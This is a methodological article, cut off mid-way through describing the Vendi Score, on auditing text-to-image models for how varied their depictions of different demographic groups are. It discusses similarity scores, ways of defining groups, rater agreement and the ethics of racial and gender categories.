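# Comparing the Diversity of Generated Images Across Demographic Groups: Methods and Ethics of Bias Audits

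## What a diversity audit measures

A diversity audit compares how varied a generative model's outputs are for different demographic groups. Most audits cover text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. The auditor generates a set of pictures for each group, scores how much the pictures within each set differ from one another, and compares the scores.

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran such a comparison on Stable Diffusion XL, a downloadable model that the company Stability AI released in 2023. Ask it for a Middle Eastern man and, by their account, a bearded, brown-skinned man in traditional dress comes back nearly every time. That description rests on a very small sample that they looked through by hand, as they concede. So they went on to measure 1,000 images for each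 of six racial groups, and there the Middle Eastern faces resembled one another most and the White faces least. (The measurement pooled men and women and compared only faces, so it supports the general impression of sameness but not the particular claim about beards and robes.)

No single picture in such a set is wrong, since many Middle Eastern men have beards. The fault, if it is one, is in the set as a whole, so checking pictures one at a time won't reveal it.

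### From a prompt to a number

A text-to-image model usually returns a different picture each time it runs on the same prompt, and an audit depends on this variation. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means its developers added random noise to a huge number of captioned images and trained a neural network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt. The prompt "A photo of a man" leaves almost everything open, including the man's age, build, clothes and background. The starting noise determines these details, so different noise gives a different man. Most programs let the user reproduce a picture by reusing the number that sets the starting noise, called the seed, and keeping every other setting the same.

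An image model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over images. An auditor samples from that distribution and estimates how spread out it is.

Auditors compare images using an encoder, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, called an embedding. Comparing pixels directly would work poorly, because moving a portrait slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel but not the person shown. Training places the embeddings of similar images near each other, and what counts as similar depends on the training. For example, an encoder may be trained to tell individuals apart or to match pictures with captions. AlDahoul and colleagues took their embeddings from a classifier they had built to recognise race and gender, so their results measure similarity as that classifier represents it.

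A similarity function then says how close two embeddings are. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With only two numbers per image, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Averaging over every pair in a set of $n$ images gives the mean pairwise similarity:

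$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s(x_i,x_j)$$

A diversity audit can measure variety by averaging the similarity between every pair of images in a group. A higher average means less variety. For 1,000 images, the average covers 499,500 pairs. AlDahoul and colleagues calculated each image's average similarity to all the other images of people of the same race, and the mean of those averages equals the average over all pairs.

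### Who appears, and how varied they are

A diversity audit can measure two things that people often confuse. Representation is how often each group appears when the prompt names no group. Within-group variety is how much the people in a group differ from each other when the model depicts that group.

A toy example shows how they differ. Suppose a model, given the prompt "a photo of a man", returns eight portraits, four of men from group A and four of men from group B. Suppose also that only three traits matter, and that the similarity of two portraits is the share of these traits they have in common.

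| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| beard, glasses, suit | beard, no glasses, robe |
| no beard, no glasses, suit | beard, no glasses, robe |
| beard, no glasses, robe | beard, no glasses, robe |
| no beard, glasses, robe | beard, glasses, robe |

The model represents the two groups equally, with four men from each, but its images of group B are less varied. Any two men in group A share exactly one of the three traits, so their mean pairwise similarity is 0.33. In group B, three pairs are identical and the other three differ only in the glasses, so the mean is 0.83. A second model would fail on representation but pass on variety if it returned seven men from group A and one from group B for the same prompt, but varied its images of group B as much as those of group A whenever a prompt asked for group B by name.

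Real audits of representation also leave the second question open. In *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, human raters sorted 1,200 pictures of American hospital executives. Men appeared in 86.5% of the 400 pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E and 50.3% of those from Google's Imagen. Imagen does well on gender, but we can't tell from this kind of tally whether its 198 women differ from one another or are the same woman in different clothes.

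Poor representation can also make variety within a group impossible to measure from neutral prompts. For *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, researchers generated 100 headshots of "a financial manager" with an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. Thirty observers sorted them by race and gender, which gave 85 White men, 11 White women, 3 non-White men and 1 non-White woman. Measuring variety requires comparing pairs of images, so it can't be done for non-White women with only one image. For this practical reason, auditors who want to measure variety usually name the group in the prompt.

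Balancing which groups appear and increasing variety within a group also require different remedies. Given "a photo of a person", Stable Diffusion XL produced White people 47% of the time and men 65% of the time. To even this out, AlDahoul and colleagues made twelve adjusted versions of the model, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system pick among them at random. This balances the groups, but there is no reason to expect it to make Middle Eastern men, for example, look more varied, because each version was trained on Stable Diffusion's own images, which already lacked that variety. To increase variety, they had to build a separate model, which they trained on real photographs from the website Flickr.

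Most research has focused on representation. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that most of them classify the people in the pictures and then report how close the groups come to parity. Its headings include default generation, occupations, characteristics, stereotypical objects, image quality, power relations and explicit content, but none covers how much the members of one group resemble each other.

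Some of the confusion comes from the word "diversity." In work on fairness, it often means the presence of people from different social groups, especially groups with less power. In work on measuring generative models, it tends to mean variety in any attribute. The Vendi Score, for example, can be read as the effective number of completely dissimilar items in a set, and it works the same way on handbags as on faces. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, which is about text models, Dhingra (2026) attributes the confusion to researchers seldom stating what a task is for. Variation is an error in answers to a factual question but the goal in a brainstorm. Where the aim is fair depiction, Dhingra distinguishes erasure, in which a group is missing from outputs whose prompts left identity open, from stereotyping, in which the group appears only in a narrow range of roles. Erasure is a failure of representation,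 while stereotyping overlaps with low within-group variety but is not the same thing.

### Quality and stereotype are separate matters

The toy example shows why. If every man in group B wore a suit instead of a robe, the mean pairwise similarity would still be 0.83, because the score depends on whether the men dress alike, not on what they wear. A set of identical bankers and a set of identical terrorists would get the same score, though hardly anyone would call them equally harmful. Conversely, a hundred men who differ in age, face, build and setting but all carry a gun could get a fairly high variety score, so an auditor concerned about the guns has to count them directly.

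Poor image quality can raise a diversity score. A model could draw one group so badly, with distorted features or extra heads, that no two pictures look alike and the set scores as more varied than a set of sharp but repetitive pictures of another group. Some of the researchers in the survey by Wan and colleagues also treat unequal quality as a bias in its own right, meaning that a model makes better pictures, or pictures that match the prompt better, for one gender than for another. The financial-manager team replaced any picture that showed several people, an unclear face or distortions before using the set. An audit needs a similar filter, with the same rule for every group and a record of how many pictures it removed from each, because those counts are also a finding.

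An auditor also has to decide what should vary. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* compares images whose prompts differ only in a gender word, and reports differences beyond the face, such as which musical instrument appears. A diversity score based on the whole image would rise if a model put the same face in front of forty different backgrounds, while a score based only on faces would not detect that forty people were wearing identical robes.

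### Why anyone expected unequal variety

People tend to judge members of a group they do not belong to as more alike than members of their own. Psychologists call this the out-group homogeneity effect and have studied it for decades. George Quattrone and Edward Jones published an early study of it in 1980. *Asymmetries in Judgements of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Devos, Comby and Deschamps, 1996) describes their method, in which people simply rate a whole group on a scale that can run from "almost all are alike" to "all are completely different".

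Some later researchers asked people to mark the range on a scale that would contain half the group, or to distribute a hundred imaginary members along the scale. Others asked what percentage of the group fits its stereotype and what percentage contradicts it. The first kind of question measures perceived dispersion and the second measures perceived stereotypicality. Devos and colleagues report that the two seem to be uncorrelated. People therefore seem to judge how varied a group is separately from how stereotypical it is, much as variety and stereotyping are separate properties of a set of images.

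Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn (2007) pooled 173 independent samples with 12,078 participants and found a small, reliable tendency for people to see more variety in their own group than in other groups. An earlier meta-analysis, *Perceptions of Ingroup and Outgroup Variability* (Mullen and Hu, 1989), also found a small effect. It was strongest for real, enduring groups and weakest for groups created in the laboratory. It reversed for small minorities, whose members saw their own group as more uniform.

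The effect also does not always run in the direction that a critic of image generators might assume. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, questioned Black and White American students about each other in three studies and a wider population in a fourth. The Black participants showed the usual effect, but the White students did not. One reading is that the White students' questionnaire answers reflected their views about how one ought to talk about ethnic groups. Brain imaging, where politeness should matter less, has not settled the question. Reggev, Brodie and colleagues (2020), in *Human Face-Selective Cortex Does Not Distinguish between Members of a Racial Outgroup*, scanned 29 White viewers and found that a face-processing region distinguished between different White faces but not between different Black ones. In *Distinct patterns of neural response to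 faces from different races*, by contrast, the response depended on which set of faces people saw, not on whether the viewers were Asian or White. Asian faces produced the most adaptation (a weaker response to repeated faces).

Sometimes one set of pictures is more uniform than another regardless of who is looking, which should concern an auditor. The same may be true of groups of people. Guinote and colleagues (2002) had groups with more and less power interact, then had outside observers rate them, some of whom did not know which group held the power. The results suggest that members of powerful groups did behave more variably. *They're All the Same!... but for Several Different Reasons* (Rubin and Badea, 2012) lists a group's actual variability, its social position, and the perceiver's own group membership among the influences on how varied the group seems.

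Less of this carries over to a model than the shared vocabulary suggests, because the human effect depends on the perceiver's own group, and Stable Diffusion belongs to no group. Devos and colleagues mention that some psychologists require studies of natural groups to include judges from each group, so that real differences between the groups are not mistaken for bias. An auditor cannot do the same with Stable Diffusion, and has to compare its images with real photographs of each group instead.

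One explanation of the human effect has a plausible counterpart in training. Small samples tend to miss the extremes, so someone who meets few members of a group will usually underestimate how much they vary, even with faultless reasoning. When AlDahoul and colleagues examined 88,714 faces from part of the collection behind Stable Diffusion, their classifier labelled 63% of them White. A model trained on fewer examples of a group might similarly learn less of that group's variation, but this is a conjecture that the psychological evidence does not establish.

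Edward Said's account in *Orientalism* (1978) fits the case better in one respect, because it concerns a stock of images rather than an individual's judgement. AlDahoul and colleagues summarise it as a critique of the West's habit of depicting Eastern peoples through reductive and homogeneous imagery, and they give it as their reason for measuring sameness. If Western pictures of the Middle East repeat a few types, a model that learns from those pictures should repeat them too. The Middle Eastern result is consistent with this. But White faces were more varied than those of every other group in the test, including Latin Americans, whom Said's account does not cover. Orientalism was a good reason to measure sameness, but it does not identify the cause of the results.

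### The steps of an audit

1. Decide what ought to vary: faces, ages, clothing or the whole picture.
2. Define the groups, and how a picture gets into one. Either the prompt names the group (a prompted group), or a person or a model sorts the pictures afterwards (a classified group).
3. Choose the encoder, the similarity function and the score, and try them on reference photographs, meaning real photographs of people from each group. If the encoder already rates real members of one group as more alike, part of any gap in the generated pictures may come from the encoder or from the choice of photographs. It is best to learn this before seeing a result one would like to keep.
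4. Generate the pictures, with prompts that differ only in the group's name, equal numbers for each group, identical settings and a fresh seed every time. Log refusals and unusable pictures by group.
5. Score each set, compare the scores, and estimate how far the difference could move with another batch of seeds.
6. Look at the pictures. The Middle Eastern faces in the opening case had a mean similarity of 0.61, and that figure cannot tell anyone whether the faces share a beard, a jawline or a camera angle.
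7. Judge whether the difference is unfair, and to whom, before trying to remove it. A developer could close the gap by making the White faces as monotonous as the rest, and nobody would be better off.

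## Defining the groups to be compared

The people in generated images do not exist, so an auditor cannot ask them how they identify or look it up in records. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues designed their audit of three image generators, *Stable Bias* (2023), around this difficulty. They argue that invented people have no gender or ethnicity, only features that viewers read as signs of one. Labelling a folder of images "Black women" is therefore a decision by the labeller that affects the audit's score.

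Auditors assign images to demographic groups in three ways. They name the group in the prompt (a prompted group), sort the images by how the people in them look (a classified group), or write a prompt that hints at the group, for example with a surname (a proxy group). A model can do well with one method and badly with another, because each measures something different.

### Naming the group in the prompt

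Luccioni and colleagues filled the template "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work" with every combination of 17 ethnicity phrases and four gender phrases. Naming the group in the prompt is convenient because the auditor can generate as many images of each group as the budget allows, the prompts differ by a word or two, and nobody has to decide which group a face belongs to. The comparison shows how the model responds to a word, which is useful to know because users type such words when they want a picture of, for example, a Korean grandmother.

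The model may also draw someone whom most viewers would place in another group, despite the word in the prompt. A few such images make a set look more varied than it is. Removing them with a classifier would leave only the people who look Korean enough to the classifier, and might remove some real variety along with the errors. It would be safer for an auditor to have people check a sample from each set, report how many images match the prompt, and give the score with and without the mismatches.

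The choice of word matters too. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, observed that image models tend to do better when a prompt states an attribute, as "firewoman" does, than when the model has to supply it from background knowledge, as with "pope". Their test prompts also include "geisha" and "samurai". These words are useful for catching models that insert diversity where it doesn't belong, but they would be poor group names in a diversity audit. A set of samurai images will look uniform because of the armour, however the model depicts Japanese men in general.

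### Sorting the images afterwards

A classified group depends on what a viewer perceives or a program detects. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) explains that "race" covers several things that researchers measure in different ways: how people describe themselves, which box they tick on a form, what others take them to be, what they believe others take them to be, and physical features such as skin colour and hair texture. These measures can give different results for the same person. A generated person has no self-description and ticks no boxes, so auditors can measure only appearance and how viewers interpret it, and careful auditors therefore write "perceived race".

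Sorting images after they are generated lets the auditor use a prompt such as "a nurse", so no racial word steers the model, and the groups match what viewers will see. But the auditor can't control how many images fall into each group. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 150 prompts 100 times each on Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and their classifier labelled only 172 of the results Black.

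A less obvious problem is that the classifier determines which images are counted in each group. If it labels men as Middle Eastern only when they have beards, every man in that group will have a beard, and the group's low variety score will reflect the classifier's selection as much as the generator's output.

### Hinting at the group

Mucher and colleagues used three kinds of proxy prompt, with 50 examples of each: "A person who works as a [occupation]", "A person from [geographic area]" and "A person with the last name [surname]". They borrowed the idea from American discrimination cases, where courts accept such proxies as evidence. These prompts show what the model associates with a name, a place or a job. They are also closer to ordinary use than a prompt that names a race, and census figures exist for each kind of proxy.

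A proxy such as a city or surname can cover several demographic groups. Baltimore has residents of every race, so varied images for "a person from Baltimore" may just show people of several races. Surnames separate people better, though unevenly. For "Chen", "Kim" and "Schmidt", the racial mix in the images was close to the mix among Americans with those names. For "Charles", a surname whose bearers are more often Black, the models generated too few Black people. An auditor who treated the "Charles" images as a sample of Black Americans would partly be measuring variety among people of other races. Mucher and colleagues avoid this by also classifying each image by perceived race, so they can compare images by that or by prompt.

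They also appended a long instruction to each prompt, asking for an ID-style portrait with a neutral expression, symmetrical framing and a clean background. The instruction makes faces easier to classify and skin easier to measure, but it also removes most of the variety in pose, setting and mood. An auditor who cares about that variety would have to leave the instruction out and accept less reliable labels.

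### How well raters and classifiers agree

With no true answer to check against, the best available test of a label is whether different raters give the same one. Raw agreement is misleading here. If two people each label 90 of 100 images White and 10 Hispanic, they would agree on about 82 by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

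Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two raters in the example agree on 94 images, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, so their agreement is considerably weaker than 94% suggests.

Mucher and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to put every person into exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. Two team members then labelled 300 randomly chosen images. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between the humans and Gemini. Both values count as "substantial" by a common convention, and Gemini agreed with the humans only slightly less than they agreed with each other.

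Agreement was weaker for the Hispanic label than overall, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of only 0.463. Of the disagreements about that label, 59% were between Hispanic and White and 33% between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the humans labeled them White, but the two humans also often disagreed with each other. A better classifier can't fix this because, as Mucher and colleagues note, people described as Hispanic can have any appearance.

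Such errors could bias a diversity audit's scores in a particular direction. If a classifier moves some White-looking faces into the Hispanic set, that set will probably look more varied than it would under human labels, and the White set may lose some of its less typical members. An auditor can test for this by rescoring the groups under each rater's labels. If the groups' ranking changes, the result depends on whose labels are used.

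Other classifiers also have trouble with similar groups. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) compared three classifiers and found that FairFace, which is widely used, did well on race overall but often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. The study dropped both categories and kept White, Black, Asian and Indian. That choice is honest, but such an audit would leave out Middle Eastern faces, which AlDahoul and colleagues found to be the most alike of any group.

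Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether racial labels mean the same thing across datasets. They trained one classifier on each of four sets of face photographs, all using roughly the categories Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, and then ran all four classifiers on the same faces. Agreement among the classifiers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White.

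The datasets seem to follow somewhat different rules about who belongs in which group. To test whether the classifiers disagreed simply because each had seen too few faces, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, classifiers trained on parts of one dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different whole datasets, despite having far less data.

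It would be natural to conclude that "Black" is the safest category, since it had the highest agreement. Khan and Fu draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups and measured agreement again:

| Ethnic group | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Korean | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 0.47 |
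| Balochi | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed about Gambians and not about Ethiopians, which suggests that the datasets define the category Black narrowly. Each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the differences are large. Among people labelled White, the classifiers agreed most about blonds. These results are some evidence for the problem raised earlier with the bearded men. High agreement can mean that a category includes only its most typical members, so an audit that sorts images this way may find homogeneity that its own classifier helped to create.

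### What goes into a category

No standard list of categories exists. *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues, 2020) examined 92 databases of face images and found no consistent scheme for race. One database, from Radboud University in the Netherlands, has two categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". Another has "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian". Fifteen of the 92 have a race label for each image, and the creators of only six explained how they assigned the labels.

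Audits of image generators differ just as much:

| Audit | Racial or ethnic groups | How images got into them |
|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | 17 phrases, including "Latinx", "First Nation" and "Multiracial" | Named in the prompt |
| Friedrich and colleagues | African, East-Asian, Indian, Western | Classifier |
| *Embedding Arithmetic* | White, Black, Asian, Indian | Classifier |
| Mucher and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other | Classifier |

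Audits divide people into different categories, so results for "Asian" from two audits may concern different people. Two of these audits have a separate category for Indian people, while the only labels available to Gemini for a generated Indian woman would be Asian or Other. In the audit by Friedrich and colleagues, a Mexican woman has to be classified as African, East-Asian, Indian or Western. They acknowledge that their categories are simplifications and that other divisions would be equally valid.

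Official categories also change. Hanna and colleagues recount that US census interviewers recorded people's race until 1960, when the census began to let people state their own. A 1977 federal directive listed Hispanics as a group alongside Black and White people. The 1997 revision made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race and allowed people to choose more than one race. Before 1952, when American citizenship could depend on being White, people cited Iranians as evidence both for and against others' claims to whiteness. If an auditor uses a country's census categories, readers there will recognise them, but the categories may not suit a model with users all over the world.

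Broad labels cause a further problem, peculiar to diversity audits, because a group's score depends on the mix of populations within it. Suppose a model's Korean faces have a mean pairwise similarity of 0.8, as do its Filipino faces, while a Korean and a Filipino face have an average similarity of 0.4, and its White faces score 0.7. In a large set that is half Korean and half Filipino, half of all pairs are mixed, so the mean for "Asian" is 0.6. Asians then look more varied than White people, although the model draws each Asian population with less variety. If the set is 90% Korean instead, only 18% of the pairs are mixed, the mean rises to 0.73, and Asians look less varied than White people, even though the model draws each population as before.

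The breadth of a group's label partly determines the measured variety of its images. It helps to compare labels of similar breadth, such as "Korean" with "Norwegian" instead of "Korean" with "White", and to score the narrower groups separately before pooling them. Whether two labels are similarly broad is still a judgement, since no one has a neutral way to measure how broad a population is. Reference photographs help with that judgement because they show how much variety each label covers among real people.

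### Gender and combinations of groups

Most classifiers offer only two genders. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, which tries to infer gender from photographs or video. Of these papers, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as based on bodily features. A program that offers only two genders can't classify a non-binary person correctly. Keyes argues that errors amount to discrimination when they fall mainly on one population, and rejects the defence that trans people are few and every algorithm makes some errors.

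Some of the harms of misgendering that Keyes describes, such as software that alerts security staff to a trans person in a public bathroom, require a real person, so they do not arise for generated faces. But the reference photographs in an audit show real people, and the objection applies to them in full. Keyes's argument about erasure applies to generated images too, because an audit that sorts everyone into men and women cannot show how a model depicts anyone else.

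Prompts can partly fill the gap. Luccioni and colleagues included "non-binary person" among their gender phrases, and an auditor can measure how varied the resulting images are. This shows what the model produces in response to the phrase, not how non-binary people look, since they have no common look. When the same researchers used a program to caption their images of people at work, over 97% of the captions used gendered words and none used "non-binary", so an auditor who relied on such captions would not find this group.

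Combining demographic categories multiplies the number of groups to compare. Luccioni and colleagues combined four gender phrases with 17 ethnicity phrases to make 68 prompts, and generated 2,040 images, or 30 per prompt. Divided equally among three image generators, these give each generator ten images per combination, which make only 45 pairs. Using 1,000 images per group, as AlDahoul and colleagues did, would require 68,000 images from each generator. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) found that automated audits that look at combinations usually stop at gender and race, and the number of images required may be one reason.

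An audit that doesn't test combinations of race and gender can miss a problem, because a model could produce varied images of Black men and of White women and still draw the same Black woman repeatedly. Pooling genders can also create a misleading gap between groups. If "a Middle Eastern person" yields nearly all men and "a White person" yields men and women equally, the White set will probably score as more varied for that reason alone. Naming a gender in every prompt removes this difference. An auditor with a limited budget does better to choose a few combinations in advance, and state why, than to generate ten images of every combination.

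### Why "White" is an unusual word to put in a prompt

People often mention race only when it departs from what they take to be the norm, an example of what linguists call markedness. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 3,200 images with Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Both models depicted over 96% of the people as White. Balestri connects this result with earlier work finding that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, tends to apply the plain word "person" to White and male faces and to mark race or gender for others.

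The prompts "a White man" and "a Black man" match in grammar but perhaps not in effect. If most web captions for pictures of White men don't mention race, the pictures whose captions do say "White" are an unusual subset, and the word may push the model towards whatever that subset contains. This could raise or lower the variety score. An auditor can easily check by generating one set of images with "a White man" and another with "a man", having raters pick out the men they perceive as White in the second set, and comparing the variety of those images with that of the first set. If the two differ much, the gap between White and other groups depends on the wording of the prompt.

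### What happens when a prompt names an identity

The most detailed evidence about identity prompts comes from text generation. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether a language model can stand in for people from a particular group. They recruited 3,200 participants and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, age, disability and combinations of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four language models answered the same open questions when told to speak from the perspective of, for example, a woman living in America. The researchers collected 100 responses per identity from each model and each of the two sets of participants.

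Wang and colleagues first tested whether models answering as a member of a group sounded more like its members or like outsiders imitating them. On the question of what life is like for the group in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures on each of four models. The models' answers as a "White person" were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 comparisons for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. They suggest that text naming a group often comes from people outside it. White people, for instance, seldom mention their own race, which fits the point about markedness.

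The researchers then found that, for nearly every model, identity and measure, the models' answers were less varied than the humans'. When they sorted answers into five categories, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually covered only three. Raising the temperature, which makes a language model's word choices more random, did not solve this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied as the humans' on any measure of meaning.

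In a final test, Wang and colleagues examined whether prompts need identity labels such as race and gender when the only goal is a wider range of ideas. They did not, as other prompts, such as short biographies that mention a cat or a favourite meal, produced at least as wide a range. Wang and colleagues object to using identity labels for this purpose because it essentializes the groups, treating an identity as a fixed inner nature that sets people apart. For example, GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!" when told to be a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when told to be a White man.

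This flattening is a gap between models and people, and it affected nearly every group, so it does not show that models flatten minorities more than others. Wang and colleagues argue separately that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional. The models date from 2023. More recently, *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas from three later language models with responses that people had written, and found that the models overemphasized racial markers and culturally coded language.

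The cause may not apply to images either. Wang and colleagues blame training that rewards a model for the most likely text, but Luccioni and colleagues credit a likelihood-based training objective with making diffusion models' images more diverse than those of other kinds of generator. The text results are therefore a good reason to suspect that "a Black woman" in an image prompt produces a narrow set of hairstyles and clothes, but testing this requires examining images.

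As one remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, and the answers often moved closer to what Black men themselves had written. The same happened for Black women, but less so for White people. An image auditor could compare prompts that name a group with prompts that use a surname as a proxy, to see whether the label itself narrows the results.

### Whether to sort people at all

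Several of these researchers think that sorting people into demographic groups is itself harmful. Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height, when it is a product of history and of how institutions treat people. Governments created many racial categories to rank and exclude people, and a dataset that presents those categories as plain facts makes them seem scientific. Scheuerman and colleagues similarly criticize face databases, whose creators mostly present race and gender as obvious and indisputable. Khan and Fu add that a single label for a billion people hides the ethnic groups within it and may reflect a stereotype of who belongs.

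Auditors can't find unequal treatment without categories. In the best-known case, which Balestri recounts, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* audit showed that commercial gender-recognition programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong more than 30% of the time on darker-skinned women. An average over all faces would have hidden the difference. Companies named in the audit later narrowed the gap substantially. Hanna and colleagues also accept the need for categories. They write that race is socially constructed but still has power, and they want researchers to measure it more carefully, not to stop measuring it.

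The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it justifies having some categories and not any particular list.

 

An auditor still has to explain why they chose these groups over others, say "perceived as" when images were grouped by perception, and publish the instructions given to the raters or the classifier. This is especially important in a diversity audit, which tests whether a model reduces a group to a type, because careless categories also do this.

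### Skin tone, self-description and clusters

Some auditors replace race with skin tone, which they can measure. The older Fitzpatrick scale has six types and describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It distinguishes lighter tones more finely than darker ones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-step Monk scale to cover the world's range better. Mucher and colleagues found neighbouring steps on the Monk scale hard to tell apart by sampling colours, so they used a continuous measure. A program picks out the pixels that show skin, averages their colour and converts it to CIELAB, a colour system with one number for lightness ($L^*$, from 0 for black to 100 for white), one for red against green ($a^*$) and one for yellow against blue ($b^*$). The last two give a hue angle:

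$$h^\circ=\arctan(b^*/a^*)$$

The hue angle captures whether skin of a given lightness looks redder or yellower, which a light-to-dark scale misses.

The program measures the colour of pixels, and a generated face has no real skin, so this method is less objective than it seems when compared with racial labelling. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale. Image generators tend to produce warm light and deep shadow, so Balestri corrected each image's colour balance against its background and measured only selected areas of the face, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

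Tone is also a poor substitute for race. Among the images that Gemini classified as Black, average lightness was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast, so "perceived as Black" and "darker than 40" select different images. Only 40 of Imagen's images had a lightness below 40. Sorting by tone also partly determines the measured diversity, because people in a narrow tone band have similar skin and an encoder that responds to colour will rate them as more alike. Tone works better as a second grouping alongside perceived race.

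Self-description is the usual standard for labeling real people, but it is unavailable for generated ones. Auditors can still use it to label reference photographs if the people in them reported their own race and gender and agreed to this use. The photographs would then carry self-described labels, while the generated images carry perceived or prompted ones. To make the two sets comparable, the same raters can label both, where possible without knowing which images are generated. Comparing the raters' labels for the photographs with the self-descriptions then shows how often they differ.

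The last option is to drop the labels and let a program group similar images. Luccioni and colleagues did this with their 2,040 images from identity prompts. They turned each image into an embedding, and an algorithm merged the closest ones step by step until 24 clusters remained. They then checked which clusters the images of 146 professions fell into. Of these profession images, 40.1% fell into one cluster, whose identity prompts mostly described White men or left gender or ethnicity unspecified.

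That sentence shows the limit of the method, since the cluster means little to a reader until someone describes it in the usual words. Hanna and colleagues raised the same objection to an earlier proposal to replace race with "race-like" categories computed from data, arguing that people will read them as race anyway. The 24 clusters also can't represent all 68 combinations of phrases. A more basic problem for a diversity audit is that a clustering algorithm puts similar images together. Every cluster therefore has low variety by design, and comparing the variety within clusters would mostly measure the algorithm.

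Clusters are more useful when the prompts name the groups. An auditor can cluster all the images together without labels, then count how many clusters each group's images fall into. If the images of White women fall into twelve clusters and an equal number of images of Black women fall into three, the auditor has found a difference in variety without asking anyone to assign a race to a face. The auditor can then look through the three clusters to see what the women in them have in common.

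## Computing a diversity score

Once an auditor has sorted the images into groups and knows how similar each pair of images within a group is, a diversity score combines those similarities into one number for each group. Every score discards some information, but which information depends on the score, so two auditors using different scores on the same images can disagree about which group is more varied.

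### Averaging the pairs

The simplest score is mean pairwise similarity, the average similarity over all pairs of images. Many researchers instead report mean pairwise distance, where distance is 1 minus similarity, so a higher value means more variety. The average is easy to explain and requires choosing only a similarity function.

With cosine similarity, the average also has a simple geometric meaning. Scale each of the $n$ embeddings to length 1 and average them to get one central point, $\bar u$. Then

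$$\bar s=\frac{n\lVert\bar u\rVert^2-1}{n-1}$$

The mean pairwise similarity therefore depends only on the number of images and how far their central point lies from the origin. Two sets of the same size get the same score if their central points are equally far from the origin, even if their images are arranged very differently.

### The Vendi Score, step by step

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure from ecology that does respond to the arrangement. Ecologists often describe the diversity of a wood by taking the entropy of its species' shares and then the exponential of that entropy. A wood with eight equally common species scores 8, and the score falls towards 1 as one species takes over. Images don't come sorted into species, so Friedman and Dieng work from the similarities instead:

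1. Write the similarities as a matrix $K$, with one row and one column per image. Every image has similarity 1 with itself, so the diagonal is all ones.
2. Divide every entry by $n$, the number of images.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $K/n$.
4. Compute their Shannon entropy, $H=-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i$, counting $0\ln 0$ as 0.
5. Take the exponential, $VS=e^{H}$.

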